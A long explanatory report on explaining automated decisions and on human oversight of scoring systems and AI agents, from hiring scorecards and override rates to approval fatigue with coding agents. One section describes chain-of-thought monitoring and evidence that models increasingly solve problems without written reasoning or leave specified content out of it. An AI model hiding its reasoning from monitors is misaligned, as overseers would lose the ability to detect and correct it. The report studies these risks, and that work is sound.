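A recruiter who sees only an applicant's score of 31 has little basis for judging it. An obvious remedy is to show her the reasons for the score, but how useful they are depends on who is using them. A reviewer needs to know whether this particular score is wrong. The rejected applicant needs to know whether the employer had the right facts about her and how she could challenge the result. An auditor, who checks the system for the employer or a regulator, needs to know how it treats applicants in general.

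### A model that anyone can read

Some models are simple enough for a person to follow from start to finish. Suppose hiring software uses the scorecard below (the numbers are invented) and recommends an interview for anyone who scores at least 45 points.

| Item | Rule | This applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant experience | 4 points a year, up to 40 | 6 years | +24 |
| Professional certificate | 15 points | Yes | +15 |
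| Skills test | 2 points for each of 10 questions | 6 right | +12 |
| Career gap over a year | Minus 20 points | Yes | −20 |
| **Total** | | | **31** |

The recruiter can see that the gap takes away as many points as five years of experience add. If she ignores the gap because the applicant was nursing a parent, she can work out that the score would be 51, enough for an interview. The applicant can check the facts, and if she really has ten years of experience, her score should be 16 points higher, which would also get her an interview. An auditor can see that the same penalty applies to everyone with a gap.

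But the auditor can't tell from the scorecard whether its rules are any good. The penalty may exist only because past managers disliked career gaps. To check whether it is justified, she would need records of how people with gaps performed once hired. She would also need the applications to count how many carers lose an interview because of the penalty.

### Explaining a model that nobody can read

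Other models combine hundreds of details in ways that no person can follow, or use a formula that the provider keeps secret. An employer using such a model may get a *post-hoc explanation*, which is an after-the-fact account of one output.

*Feature attribution* estimates how much each of the applicant's details raised or lowered her score. One method makes many slightly altered copies of her application, records how the score changes and fits a simple formula to the results. The recruiter might then see "career gap: −12, experience: +9". Unlike a scorecard, the formula only approximates what the model does with applications like this one. The same gap might have no effect on a 30-year-old's score but take 25 points off a 50-year-old's, and the recruiter wouldn't know.

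A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. Applicants often want this, but there may be several such changes. The applicant above, who was 14 points short, would have got an interview if she had had either no career gap or four more years of experience. An employer that mentioned only the experience would be telling the truth but hiding the penalty for the gap. Neither explanation would help an auditor much, because each is about one person.

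### Should employers avoid opaque models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people who make high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She points out that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it always matched the model, the model would be unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the reader doesn't know which.

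Even an explanation that matches every output can give the wrong reasons. American courts use a secret scoring system called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. Explanations can also give too little detail to be meaningful. In one of her examples, software highlights the parts of a photograph that led a model to label it a Siberian husky. The highlighting looks almost the same when the software is used to explain why the photograph might show a flute.

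Her most striking evidence is that COMPAS, an opaque model that uses more than 130 factors, may be no more accurate than three short rules. A machine learning method produced the rules, which did about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A 19-year-old man may well object to being judged by his age and sex, but he can at least see that the rule does this. Short rules also leave less room for clerical errors. If staff enter each of 130 factors correctly 99% of the time, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

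COMPAS is apparently not very complicated, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published it. The company has a commercial reason not to, because few customers would pay for a model with only three rules. She suggests that for some high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid opaque models where a readable one performs as well. A weaker law would require sellers of opaque models to report how accurate a readable one is. Employers can already ask for that comparison before they buy.

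The main reply is that some tasks need opaque models. No short scorecard can transcribe an interview or interpret a covering letter, while language models now do both well. Rudin's argument is strongest for data that comes in meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences. She accepts that deep learning greatly improved image recognition, although she thinks designers can build some interpretability into those models too. She also accepts that readable models can take more expertise to build, and that some field might need a complete black box, though she hadn't found one.

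An employer can sometimes combine a language model with a scorecard. The model could read the letter and record whether the applicant explains her career gap, and the scorecard could then use that fact. The recruiter can't follow how the model reached its answer but can check it against the letter in seconds. This works only where the employer can name the relevant facts in advance, which is hard when judging a writing sample, for example.

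### Do people decide better when they see the reasons?

Early experiments were discouraging, even for readable models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people could see the model's formula. Those who saw a formula with only two features were the best at guessing the model's predictions. However, they didn't follow the model any more closely on ordinary apartments, where most people would have done better to accept its answer.

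Seeing the formula also made people worse at noticing a big mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this number corrected the price less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. The difference almost disappeared when they added a note that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the formula also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they made their own estimate first.

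This counts against Rudin's case but doesn't refute it, because the participants were members of the public looking at one apartment at a time. Readable models may help auditors more than they help people reviewing individual cases. An auditor with an afternoon to study the same formula could notice that it ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, and have someone fix it.

The main worry about post-hoc explanations is that they persuade people without informing them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer questions from a law school admission test. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence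 were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw the words that had most influenced the AI highlighted were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference.

Two effects cancelled out in that average. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so they helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. The book reviews were a partial exception, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy for people to spot. When participants described how they had used the AI, only 17% on the reviews and 2% on the harder law school questions mentioned using the explanations to check it.

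Professionals can have the same difficulty. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half saw explanations with the AI's predictions. A sound model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, but models that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it seriously. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations didn't help clinicians recover the lost accuracy, even though they showed that the biased models were relying on irrelevant features, such as low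 bone density in patients over 80.

The same highlighting might have been more useful to an auditor. A clinician sees one odd image while treating a patient, but an auditor can look at hundreds and notice that the model keeps responding to signs of age. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends checking whether features such as age or race have a disproportionate influence across many cases. It also warns that a model may rely on the same features for its right and wrong predictions, so an auditor can't always find the cause of errors this way.

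*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) gives a more hopeful account. It treats overreliance, or accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, as a choice that depends on how much effort checking takes. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Some saw only its suggested exit, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, the highlighted route reduced overreliance because people could quickly see whether it went through a wall. It made no clear difference in smaller mazes, which were easier to solve without it. A written route ("left, left, up, right") did no better than no explanation, because it took so much effort to follow. Paying people more for right answers also reduced overreliance.

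In Dell'Acqua's model, the recruiter didn't check software that was wrong 5% of the time, because the effort of investigating was set at 0.1. An explanation that reduced that effort to 0.03 would make checking worthwhile.

Mazes are an unusually favourable case, though, because an unbroken route to the exit proves that the answer is right. The recruiter who sees "career gap: −12" can confirm that there is a gap, but not that it should count against the applicant. An explanation like "the certificate expired in March" is closer to the maze, because she can look at the certificate. The best explanations for reviewers are probably those that point to something they can quickly check.

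None of these experiments used a chatbot that justifies its answer in fluent prose. More recent evidence from medicine still gives post-hoc explanations only weak support. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions and to 88.5% when explanations were added, but the further gain was not significant. Chatbots could improve on this, since a reviewer can ask one to quote the line in the application that supports its claim. They could also make the persuasion problem worse, because they can write a convincing case for either answer.

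### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes that software give people the evidence for and against each decision they are considering, instead of recommending one. He calls this *evaluative AI*. For our applicant, the case for an interview would include her certificate and six years of experience, and the case against would include her four wrong answers and perhaps the gap. The recruiter would then have to weigh the evidence herself.

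Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version based on *weight of evidence*. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*, this is

*log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]*

The weight of a piece of evidence is positive if the evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true, and negative if it is less likely. Suppose 60% of people who turned out to be good hires had the certificate, compared with 30% of the others. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm gives the certificate a weight of 0.69 in favour of hiring. If 10% of the good hires had a career gap, compared with 12% of the others, the gap has a weight of −0.18, so it counts only slightly against the applicant. An employer with those figures would struggle to justify a scorecard that deducts more points for the gap than it adds for the certificate.

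People in the experiments decided more accurately with this kind of evidence than with recommendations or with explanations alone, and they relied on the AI less. However, under-reliance increased slightly compared with recommendations, so people more often failed to benefit when the AI was right.

Evaluative AI requires more of the recruiter's attention, which is a problem if she has 2,000 applications. Miller accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. The software also selects what evidence to show, and if its data include gaps but not the reasons for them, the sick parent will not appear on either side. An auditor would also have more to check, because two recruiters may weigh the same evidence differently.

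### Can you trust a language model's reasons?

A recruiter who asks a chatbot to assess an application usually gets reasons along with the answer. Many language models also write out their reasoning step by step before answering. This text, which researchers call a *chain of thought*, reads much like a colleague thinking aloud.

A language model's explanation of its answer isn't a record of how it reached that answer. The model produces text piece by piece, and the text doesn't show the vast number of calculations behind each piece. If an applicant's name has pushed the model towards rejection, the model can still write a sensible paragraph about her lack of recent experience, because people often justify rejections that way in the text it learned from. She may in fact lack recent experience, even if that had nothing to do with the rejection.

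A model's written steps are more informative when it can't do the task without them, much as most people need paper for long division, because at least some of the work then has to appear in the text. Safety researchers have therefore used written reasoning to monitor AI agents. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the reasoning outperformed those given only the actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had already called this opportunity "new and fragile". In March 2026, OpenAI found it reassuring that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, because they might also be bad at hiding things from a monitor.

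The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported in December that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind the announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

One of those properties is that models have to write down their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though this is still hard for them over tens of thousands of words. The institute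 tested this with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues looked at what causes these changes. They found that models that are better at predicting text can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text from other models can both give a model more control over what it writes. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but Wang and colleagues conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

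Written reasoning still helps a reviewer, mainly by exposing mistakes, such as a statement that the applicant has two years of experience when her résumé shows six. The reviewer learns much less when every step looks right, because something missing from the reasoning may have decided the outcome. The applicant can dispute the reasons she receives, but if they didn't produce the decision, proving them wrong may not change it.

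### Looking inside the model, or testing it from outside

Researchers also measure activity inside a model and look for patterns that correspond to particular concepts, such as a person's gender. In principle, this could reveal an influence that the written reasons leave out. At present it can give a provider some clues about what a model is representing, but it can't give an employer a complete and reliable account of why the model rejected someone. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. According to the forum post *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI was not yet using methods that look inside the model as a backup for reading Astra's reasoning, though it was investing more in alternatives. An employer that uses a model through a provider's online service usually can't see the model's internals.

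An auditor can test a model for bias without any explanation from it. She could take 1,000 job applications, submit each one twice with only the name changed, and compare the results. If the model recommends 300 interviews under one set of names and 240 under the other, the names probably affect its recommendations, whatever reasons it gives. Because language models can answer the same question differently each time, she should also resubmit some applications unchanged to measure how much the results vary by chance. This test could show that the model is biased but not why, and evidence of bias is enough reason for an employer to stop using it.

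## How often do reviewers in organisations overrule the system, and are they right to?

Researchers can seldom watch reviewers at work, but public agencies, journalists and lawsuits have revealed some records of what reviewers do. Many of these records include an override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. The four systems described here assessed unemployed people, women reporting abuse, medical claims and families suspected of neglect. None assessed workers, but the reviewers were ordinary employees with caseloads and managers.

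### Poland: one override in a hundred

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The software used a simple points system, not machine learning. A clerk entered the person's details and interview answers. Each entry scored from 0 to 8, and the total decided the profile, according to GISWatch, a publication on digital rights. The answers came from fixed lists. For example, the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin. HIIG reports that 2% of people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

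In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that profiling shut many unemployed people out of employment programmes and denied them a right of appeal. The clerk, who could change the profile, was therefore an important safeguard against a wrong one.

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics suggesting that clerks overruled the software that profiled unemployed people in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In many areas the computer's result was final, while in others it was only one part of the clerk's assessment. Some clerks may also have adjusted decisions to suit what the unemployed person expected. If a clerk did this by picking a different answer from the list, the software would have produced the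 profile she wanted and the statistics would not have counted an override.

The job centres stopped using the system in 2019, after what GISWatch calls a successful human rights intervention.

### What can a low override rate mean?

An override rate of 1% could mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping decisions, that the system is nearly always right, or that reviewers see plenty of errors but keep quiet about them. In the invented example below, three offices each handle 1,000 decisions and record 10 overrides.

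| Office | Wrong outputs | Errors reviewers notice | Overrides that are right | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system | 10 | 9 | 9 of 10 | 2 |
| Passive reviewers | 200 | 8 | 8 of 10 | 194 |
| Managers penalise disagreement | 200 | 120 | 10 of 10 | 190 |

The override rate is much more informative when the office also knows how often the system is wrong. Each override corrects at most one error, so if reviewers override a share *r* of outputs and a share *p* is wrong, they correct at most *r/p* of the errors. Polish clerks overrode 1% of profiles, so they could have corrected every wrong profile if only 1% were wrong, but at most a tenth of them if 10% were.

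An office could estimate *p* by asking experienced staff to decide a random sample of cases afresh, without seeing the system's answer. This would distinguish the first office from the other two. To tell those two apart, it could ask reviewers to record their own view confidentially before they see the output. Frightened reviewers would often record a different answer from the system's and then approve the output anyway, while passive ones would have little to write. Comparing offices would also help, because if two job centres with similar clients had very different override rates, their managers would be a more likely explanation than the software.

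### Spain: a score that police can only raise

Since 2007, police in most of Spain have used a system called VioGén when a woman reports abuse by a partner or former partner. It estimates how likely she is to be attacked again. An officer fills in a form of risk indicators (35 in the 2019 version), such as whether the man used a weapon. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a level of risk, which determines how much protection the woman gets. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes it as a rather simple actuarial system. Its designers took the weights from statistical research on past cases, and it did not use machine learning.

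Officers could raise the level but not lower it, and in 95% of cases they left it unchanged. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) traces this figure to a 2014 study, so it is old. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) also gives about 95%.

The one-way rule makes this figure hard to interpret. Suppose 10% of scores were wrong, half of them too high and half too low. An officer who spotted every error could correct only the scores that were too low, so she would still accept 95% of all scores.

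The New York Times found that some women whom VioGén had rated at low or no risk were attacked again, and dozens of them were murdered. Spanish officials replied that the software had helped police with limited resources protect women and had reduced repeat attacks. The deaths show that some ratings were wrong, but not how often officers could have known this. In November 2024, about 85% of the more than 100,000 active cases were in the lowest risk categories, so even a very low error rate there would affect many women.

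Comparing what happened to women afterwards wouldn't show whether officers were right to overrule the system either. A woman whose risk level an officer raises gets more protection, and if the protection works, nobody attacks her and the officer's decision looks unnecessary. Researchers would have to compare women with the same form answers and allow for the protection each received. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The New York Times, 2024) reported that the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm. According to elDiario.es, the interior ministry dismissed the Eticas audit because it rested on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk evaluations. That is a fair criticism of the interviews, but the ministry had turned down Eticas' offers to audit the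 system's data for free.

Workload may explain part of the 95%. Eticas cites research finding that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload. Raising a score also creates work, because the current rules require police to reassess a medium-risk case within 30 days, a high-risk case within seven and an extreme-risk case within three.

Those rules come from the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which took effect on 30 June 2025 and introduced VioGén-2, a new version of the system. The ministry abolished the lowest risk level, "unappreciated", acknowledging that some women at that level had later suffered attacks that could be serious. Officers can still raise the result but not lower it, and only because of signs of danger that the form's indicators don't cover. Police were still using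 the system in May 2026, according to the official *Estadísticas del Sistema VioGén* (2026).

### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per claim

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

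Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compared claims with a list of tests and treatments that the company accepted for particular illnesses. If a claim didn't match, the software sent it to a company doctor to sign the denial. PxDx used a matching rule rather than machine learning, and Cigna (2025) denies in court that it is an "algorithm". One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files.

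At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, but at two minutes each they would take 10,000 hours, enough to occupy about 30 doctors full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said that reviewing each claim manually would mean hiring many more doctors. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, so a doctor who read the files would have looked slow.

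Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a Californian class action, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approved a denial only if they agreed. It argues that they could work quickly because they relied on policies that Cigna had already based on medical evidence.

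This defence has some merit, since a doctor may not need long to see that a policy excludes a particular combination of codes. But the codes may leave out the reason for the test. One of the patients, himself a physician, had a $350 blood test because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, although it would have been hard to document one without a test. An independent reviewer read his medical record and overturned the decision seven months after the test.

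Appeals would reveal few mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to file one. ProPublica's figures also leave out the claims that doctors decided to pay after all, so they include review times but no override rate.

The judge in California dismissed the main claim for benefits but let some patients sue for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. The two sides were still collecting evidence in August 2026, and the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) sets a timetable that runs into 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut. Neither side states in the 2025 scheduling report whether Cigna still uses PxDx.

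### Allegheny County: reviewers who caught bad scores

The best evidence that reviewers can correct a system at work comes from a software fault. Staff on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, using two models trained on the county's past cases. One estimated how likely a child was to be placed outside the home, and the other how likely the child was to be reported again. If the placement score was 18 or more, the screen marked the investigation as "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

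The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some of its inputs, often entering zero where a family had a record. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen up to December 2017.

Staff investigated only 66% of the "mandatory" cases, and 57% of those the fault had wrongly put in that category. They were better still at spotting scores that were too low. Where the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited the families offered services to more than half of those with higher true scores but only 15% of the others, which suggests the hotline staff had picked up real signs of trouble.

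De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this success. Staff had heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether later recruits would do as well. The tool did not show which facts had gone into a score. This may have encouraged staff to look at the records, although listing those facts might have revealed the fault sooner. Staff corrected many individual scores but did not discover from this that the software was broken. The county has since fixed the fault.

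In "mandatory" cases, staff declined to investigate 43% of the wrongly flagged cases but also about a third of the correctly flagged ones, so the results are less impressive than they first appear. If the recalculated flag were always right, most of these overrides would have been mistakes unless at least 40% of the original flags were wrong. But the flag only predicts a child's future, while staff have to decide whether this call needs an investigation, which it may not if, for example, someone visited the family last week. The study shows that staff used information the score lacked, but it does not show that their overrides were right on the whole.

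### When overruling makes results worse

Hiring managers also have information that a test lacks, because they meet the applicants. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could choose whom to hire. People hired with the test stayed in the job about 15% longer. But among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available, hired people who left sooner.

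Hoffman, Kahn and Li conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. If managers had mostly made exceptions because they knew something useful about an applicant, more exceptions should have led to better hires, but they did not. However, the firms did not assign exceptions at random, and length of stay is only one measure of a good hire, although turnover is expensive in such jobs. The finding is also an average, so some managers may have chosen better than the test.

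Overrides can be unfair as well as inaccurate. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overruled low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This contributed to a wider racial gap in incarceration after the scores were introduced. In Allegheny, however, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that the tool or the way staff used it had significantly widened racial gaps.

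The main difference between the hotline staff and the hiring managers was probably the kind of extra information they had. A county record of earlier neglect, which the faulty software had missed, bears directly on the decision. A good impression at an interview may be weak evidence that someone will still be in a call centre job six months later. An employer should therefore ask what information its reviewers have that the system lacks, and whether it has any evidence that this information improves their decisions. It can get that evidence by comparing the outcomes of overrides with those of similar cases where reviewers followed the system, as Hoffman, Kahn and Li did for hiring.

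### Who gets the blame?

A reviewer may have good information and still not use it. The EDPS notes that people hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that a Spanish official who departs from a risk score has to justify it to superiors and takes the blame alone if something goes wrong. If the official follows the score and it is wrong, the result is treated as a failure of the protocol.

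A little arithmetic shows how strongly this could affect a reviewer's behaviour. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *q* that the system is wrong about a case. Overruling it wrongly would bring her blame *B*, and following it wrongly would bring her blame *b*. If she wants to avoid blame, she overrules only when

*q·b > (1 − q)·B*, or *q > B/(B + b)*

If a reviewer would be blamed equally for wrongly overruling the system and for wrongly accepting its output, she overrules whenever she thinks the system is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override brings four times as much blame, she overrules only when she is more than 80% sure the system is wrong. She then lets through errors she is 60% or 70% sure of, and the few overrides she makes are nearly always right. Her employer might take that accuracy as a sign of excellent oversight, but it comes from her fear of blame, as in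 the third office in the table above.

Martínez Cristóbal's argument rests on documents and theory rather than observation of officials. It fits RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons use to assess prisoners' risk, because an official who grants leave against its advice could be blamed if the prisoner reoffends. It fits VioGén less well, because officers there can only raise a score, which should be the safe choice for someone worried about blame, yet they seldom did. Trust in the score, or reluctance to take on the extra work of protecting another woman, seems a better explanation.

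Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, returned to the Polish job centres to study these pressures directly. Earlier research had concentrated on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on automated systems. Sztandar-Sztanderska combined several methods and found that public policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology itself all shaped how clerks oversaw the software. An employer who trains reviewers to resist automation bias may therefore see little improvement if their caseload and their fear of supervisors stay the same.

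Removing the fear would probably lead to more overrides, but not necessarily better ones. The managers in the hiring study were free to overrule the test, and those who most often overruled it hired people who left sooner.

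## Can people supervise AI agents that carry out whole tasks?

The hotline staff in Allegheny County saw a score but still had to make a decision. An AI agent leaves people less to decide because it carries out a multi-step task itself. A hiring agent could read 2,000 applications, write to the applicants and book the interviews, and the recruiter might not see any of its work until a candidate arrives for an interview.

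### What changes when software acts

A mistake in a ranking does no harm until someone relies on it, so a reviewer has time to catch it. When an agent carries out the whole task, its mistake may take effect before anyone reviews it. For example, if it emails a rejection to the wrong applicant, the recruiter can't unsend the message and can only apologise.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's AI model, Claude, to classify nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built. Only 0.8% of the actions, about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Nearly half of all actions were in software engineering, where people can usually undo a change before it reaches customers. The share of irreversible actions may rise as agents spread to sales and finance.

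Small errors also add up. If each step goes wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, a task of 100 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Agents correct some of their own errors but build on others. When several agents work together, one may fail to pass on information that another needs, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Agents also produce text faster than anyone can read it.

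### Four ways to supervise an agent

A person can approve each action, approve a plan before the work starts, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review the result. Suppose a developer's agent does five tasks a day and asks for 20 approvals on each, or 100 in all. With invented but plausible times, each arrangement would cost her this much attention:

| Arrangement | Time per day | What she can easily miss |
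|---|---|---|
| Approve 100 actions, 2 minutes each | 3 h 20 min | A harmful pattern across many harmless actions |
| Approve 5 plans, 6 minutes each | 30 min | Departures from the plan |
| Watch the agent work for 5 hours | 5 h | Whatever happens when her mind wanders |
| Review 5 results, 20 minutes each | 1 h 40 min | Damage done along the way |

Approving every action properly would take up over 40% of an eight-hour day. She will probably spend a few seconds on each request instead.

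### Approval fatigue

People who approve one harmless request after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue*. Anthropic says users of Claude Code, its coding agent, run it for an average of 20 hours a week.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that these users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Like the override rates in Polish job centres, this figure alone can't show that they are careless, because most of the requests are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans. They may read plans more carefully, but there is also more to disagree with in a plan, since a sound plan may still not be what they wanted.

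Planting an error is a better test of whether people can supervise an agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew that it was evaluating them but not on what. In each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

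The testers were working on a practice project, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Those who clicked fastest may also have reached the most requests, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. But even early in a session, people approved five out of six dangerous commands.

If one in 1,000 of the developer's 100 daily requests is dangerous, she will see 22 dangerous requests in a working year of 220 days. If she catches 17% of those that fall among the first 50 requests of the day and 5% of those that come later, she will stop two or three a year and approve about 20. At five seconds a request, reviewing them all takes her about eight minutes a day.

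Now suppose software handles the 95 most routine requests and she spends the same eight minutes on the other five, or about 100 seconds on each. If 90% of the dangerous requests reach her and she catches 80% of those, she stops about 16 of the 22. Her attention could still fade, because only about one in 55 of the requests she sees would be dangerous.

### From approving to interrupting

Many experienced users stop approving each step. In Anthropic's February data, newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of uninterrupted work) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent and step in when it matters.

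This may be partly right, but users who no longer approve each action have few ways to stop one other than interrupting the agent. Many interruptions also had little to do with catching errors. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Interrupting is also easiest on short jobs. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough to watch, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns ran for over 45 minutes. An agent can reduce the need for constant watching somewhat by stopping to ask when it is uncertain. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it. An agent has to choose when to ask, because stopping at every question would remove most of the autonomy that makes it useful, as Anthropic acknowledges, while never stopping would risk misreading what the user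 wants.

### How experienced developers do it

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Most of them rarely watched an agent at work. They put their effort in before it started and after it finished.

Before the agent started, some developers wrote standing instructions and lists of things it must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Many drafted a plan with the agent and split the job into small pieces that they could test separately. One had learned not to leave an agent alone with a whole project, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. Correcting an agent halfway through a task was unreliable, and a second developer usually had to stop their agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

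Developers talked most about reviewing finished work. They found it hard because they hadn't written the code and understood it only superficially. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. When developers asked for a fix, they had to check everything again in case the agent had changed something else. One developer, whose code had to fit into a larger system, still read and approved every line. Another was happy to let an agent work freely on a prototype.

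Many developers used shortcuts. They judged the work by the plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but they didn't know enough Go to find many problems.

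Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. That seems right for a prototype. But judging an agent's work by its plan fails when the agent departs from the plan, and relying on tests fails when they don't cover the fault. The conditions for oversight in the study were probably also fairly easy. The participants were heavy users who mostly gave agents small tasks, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

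### Who still reads the code?

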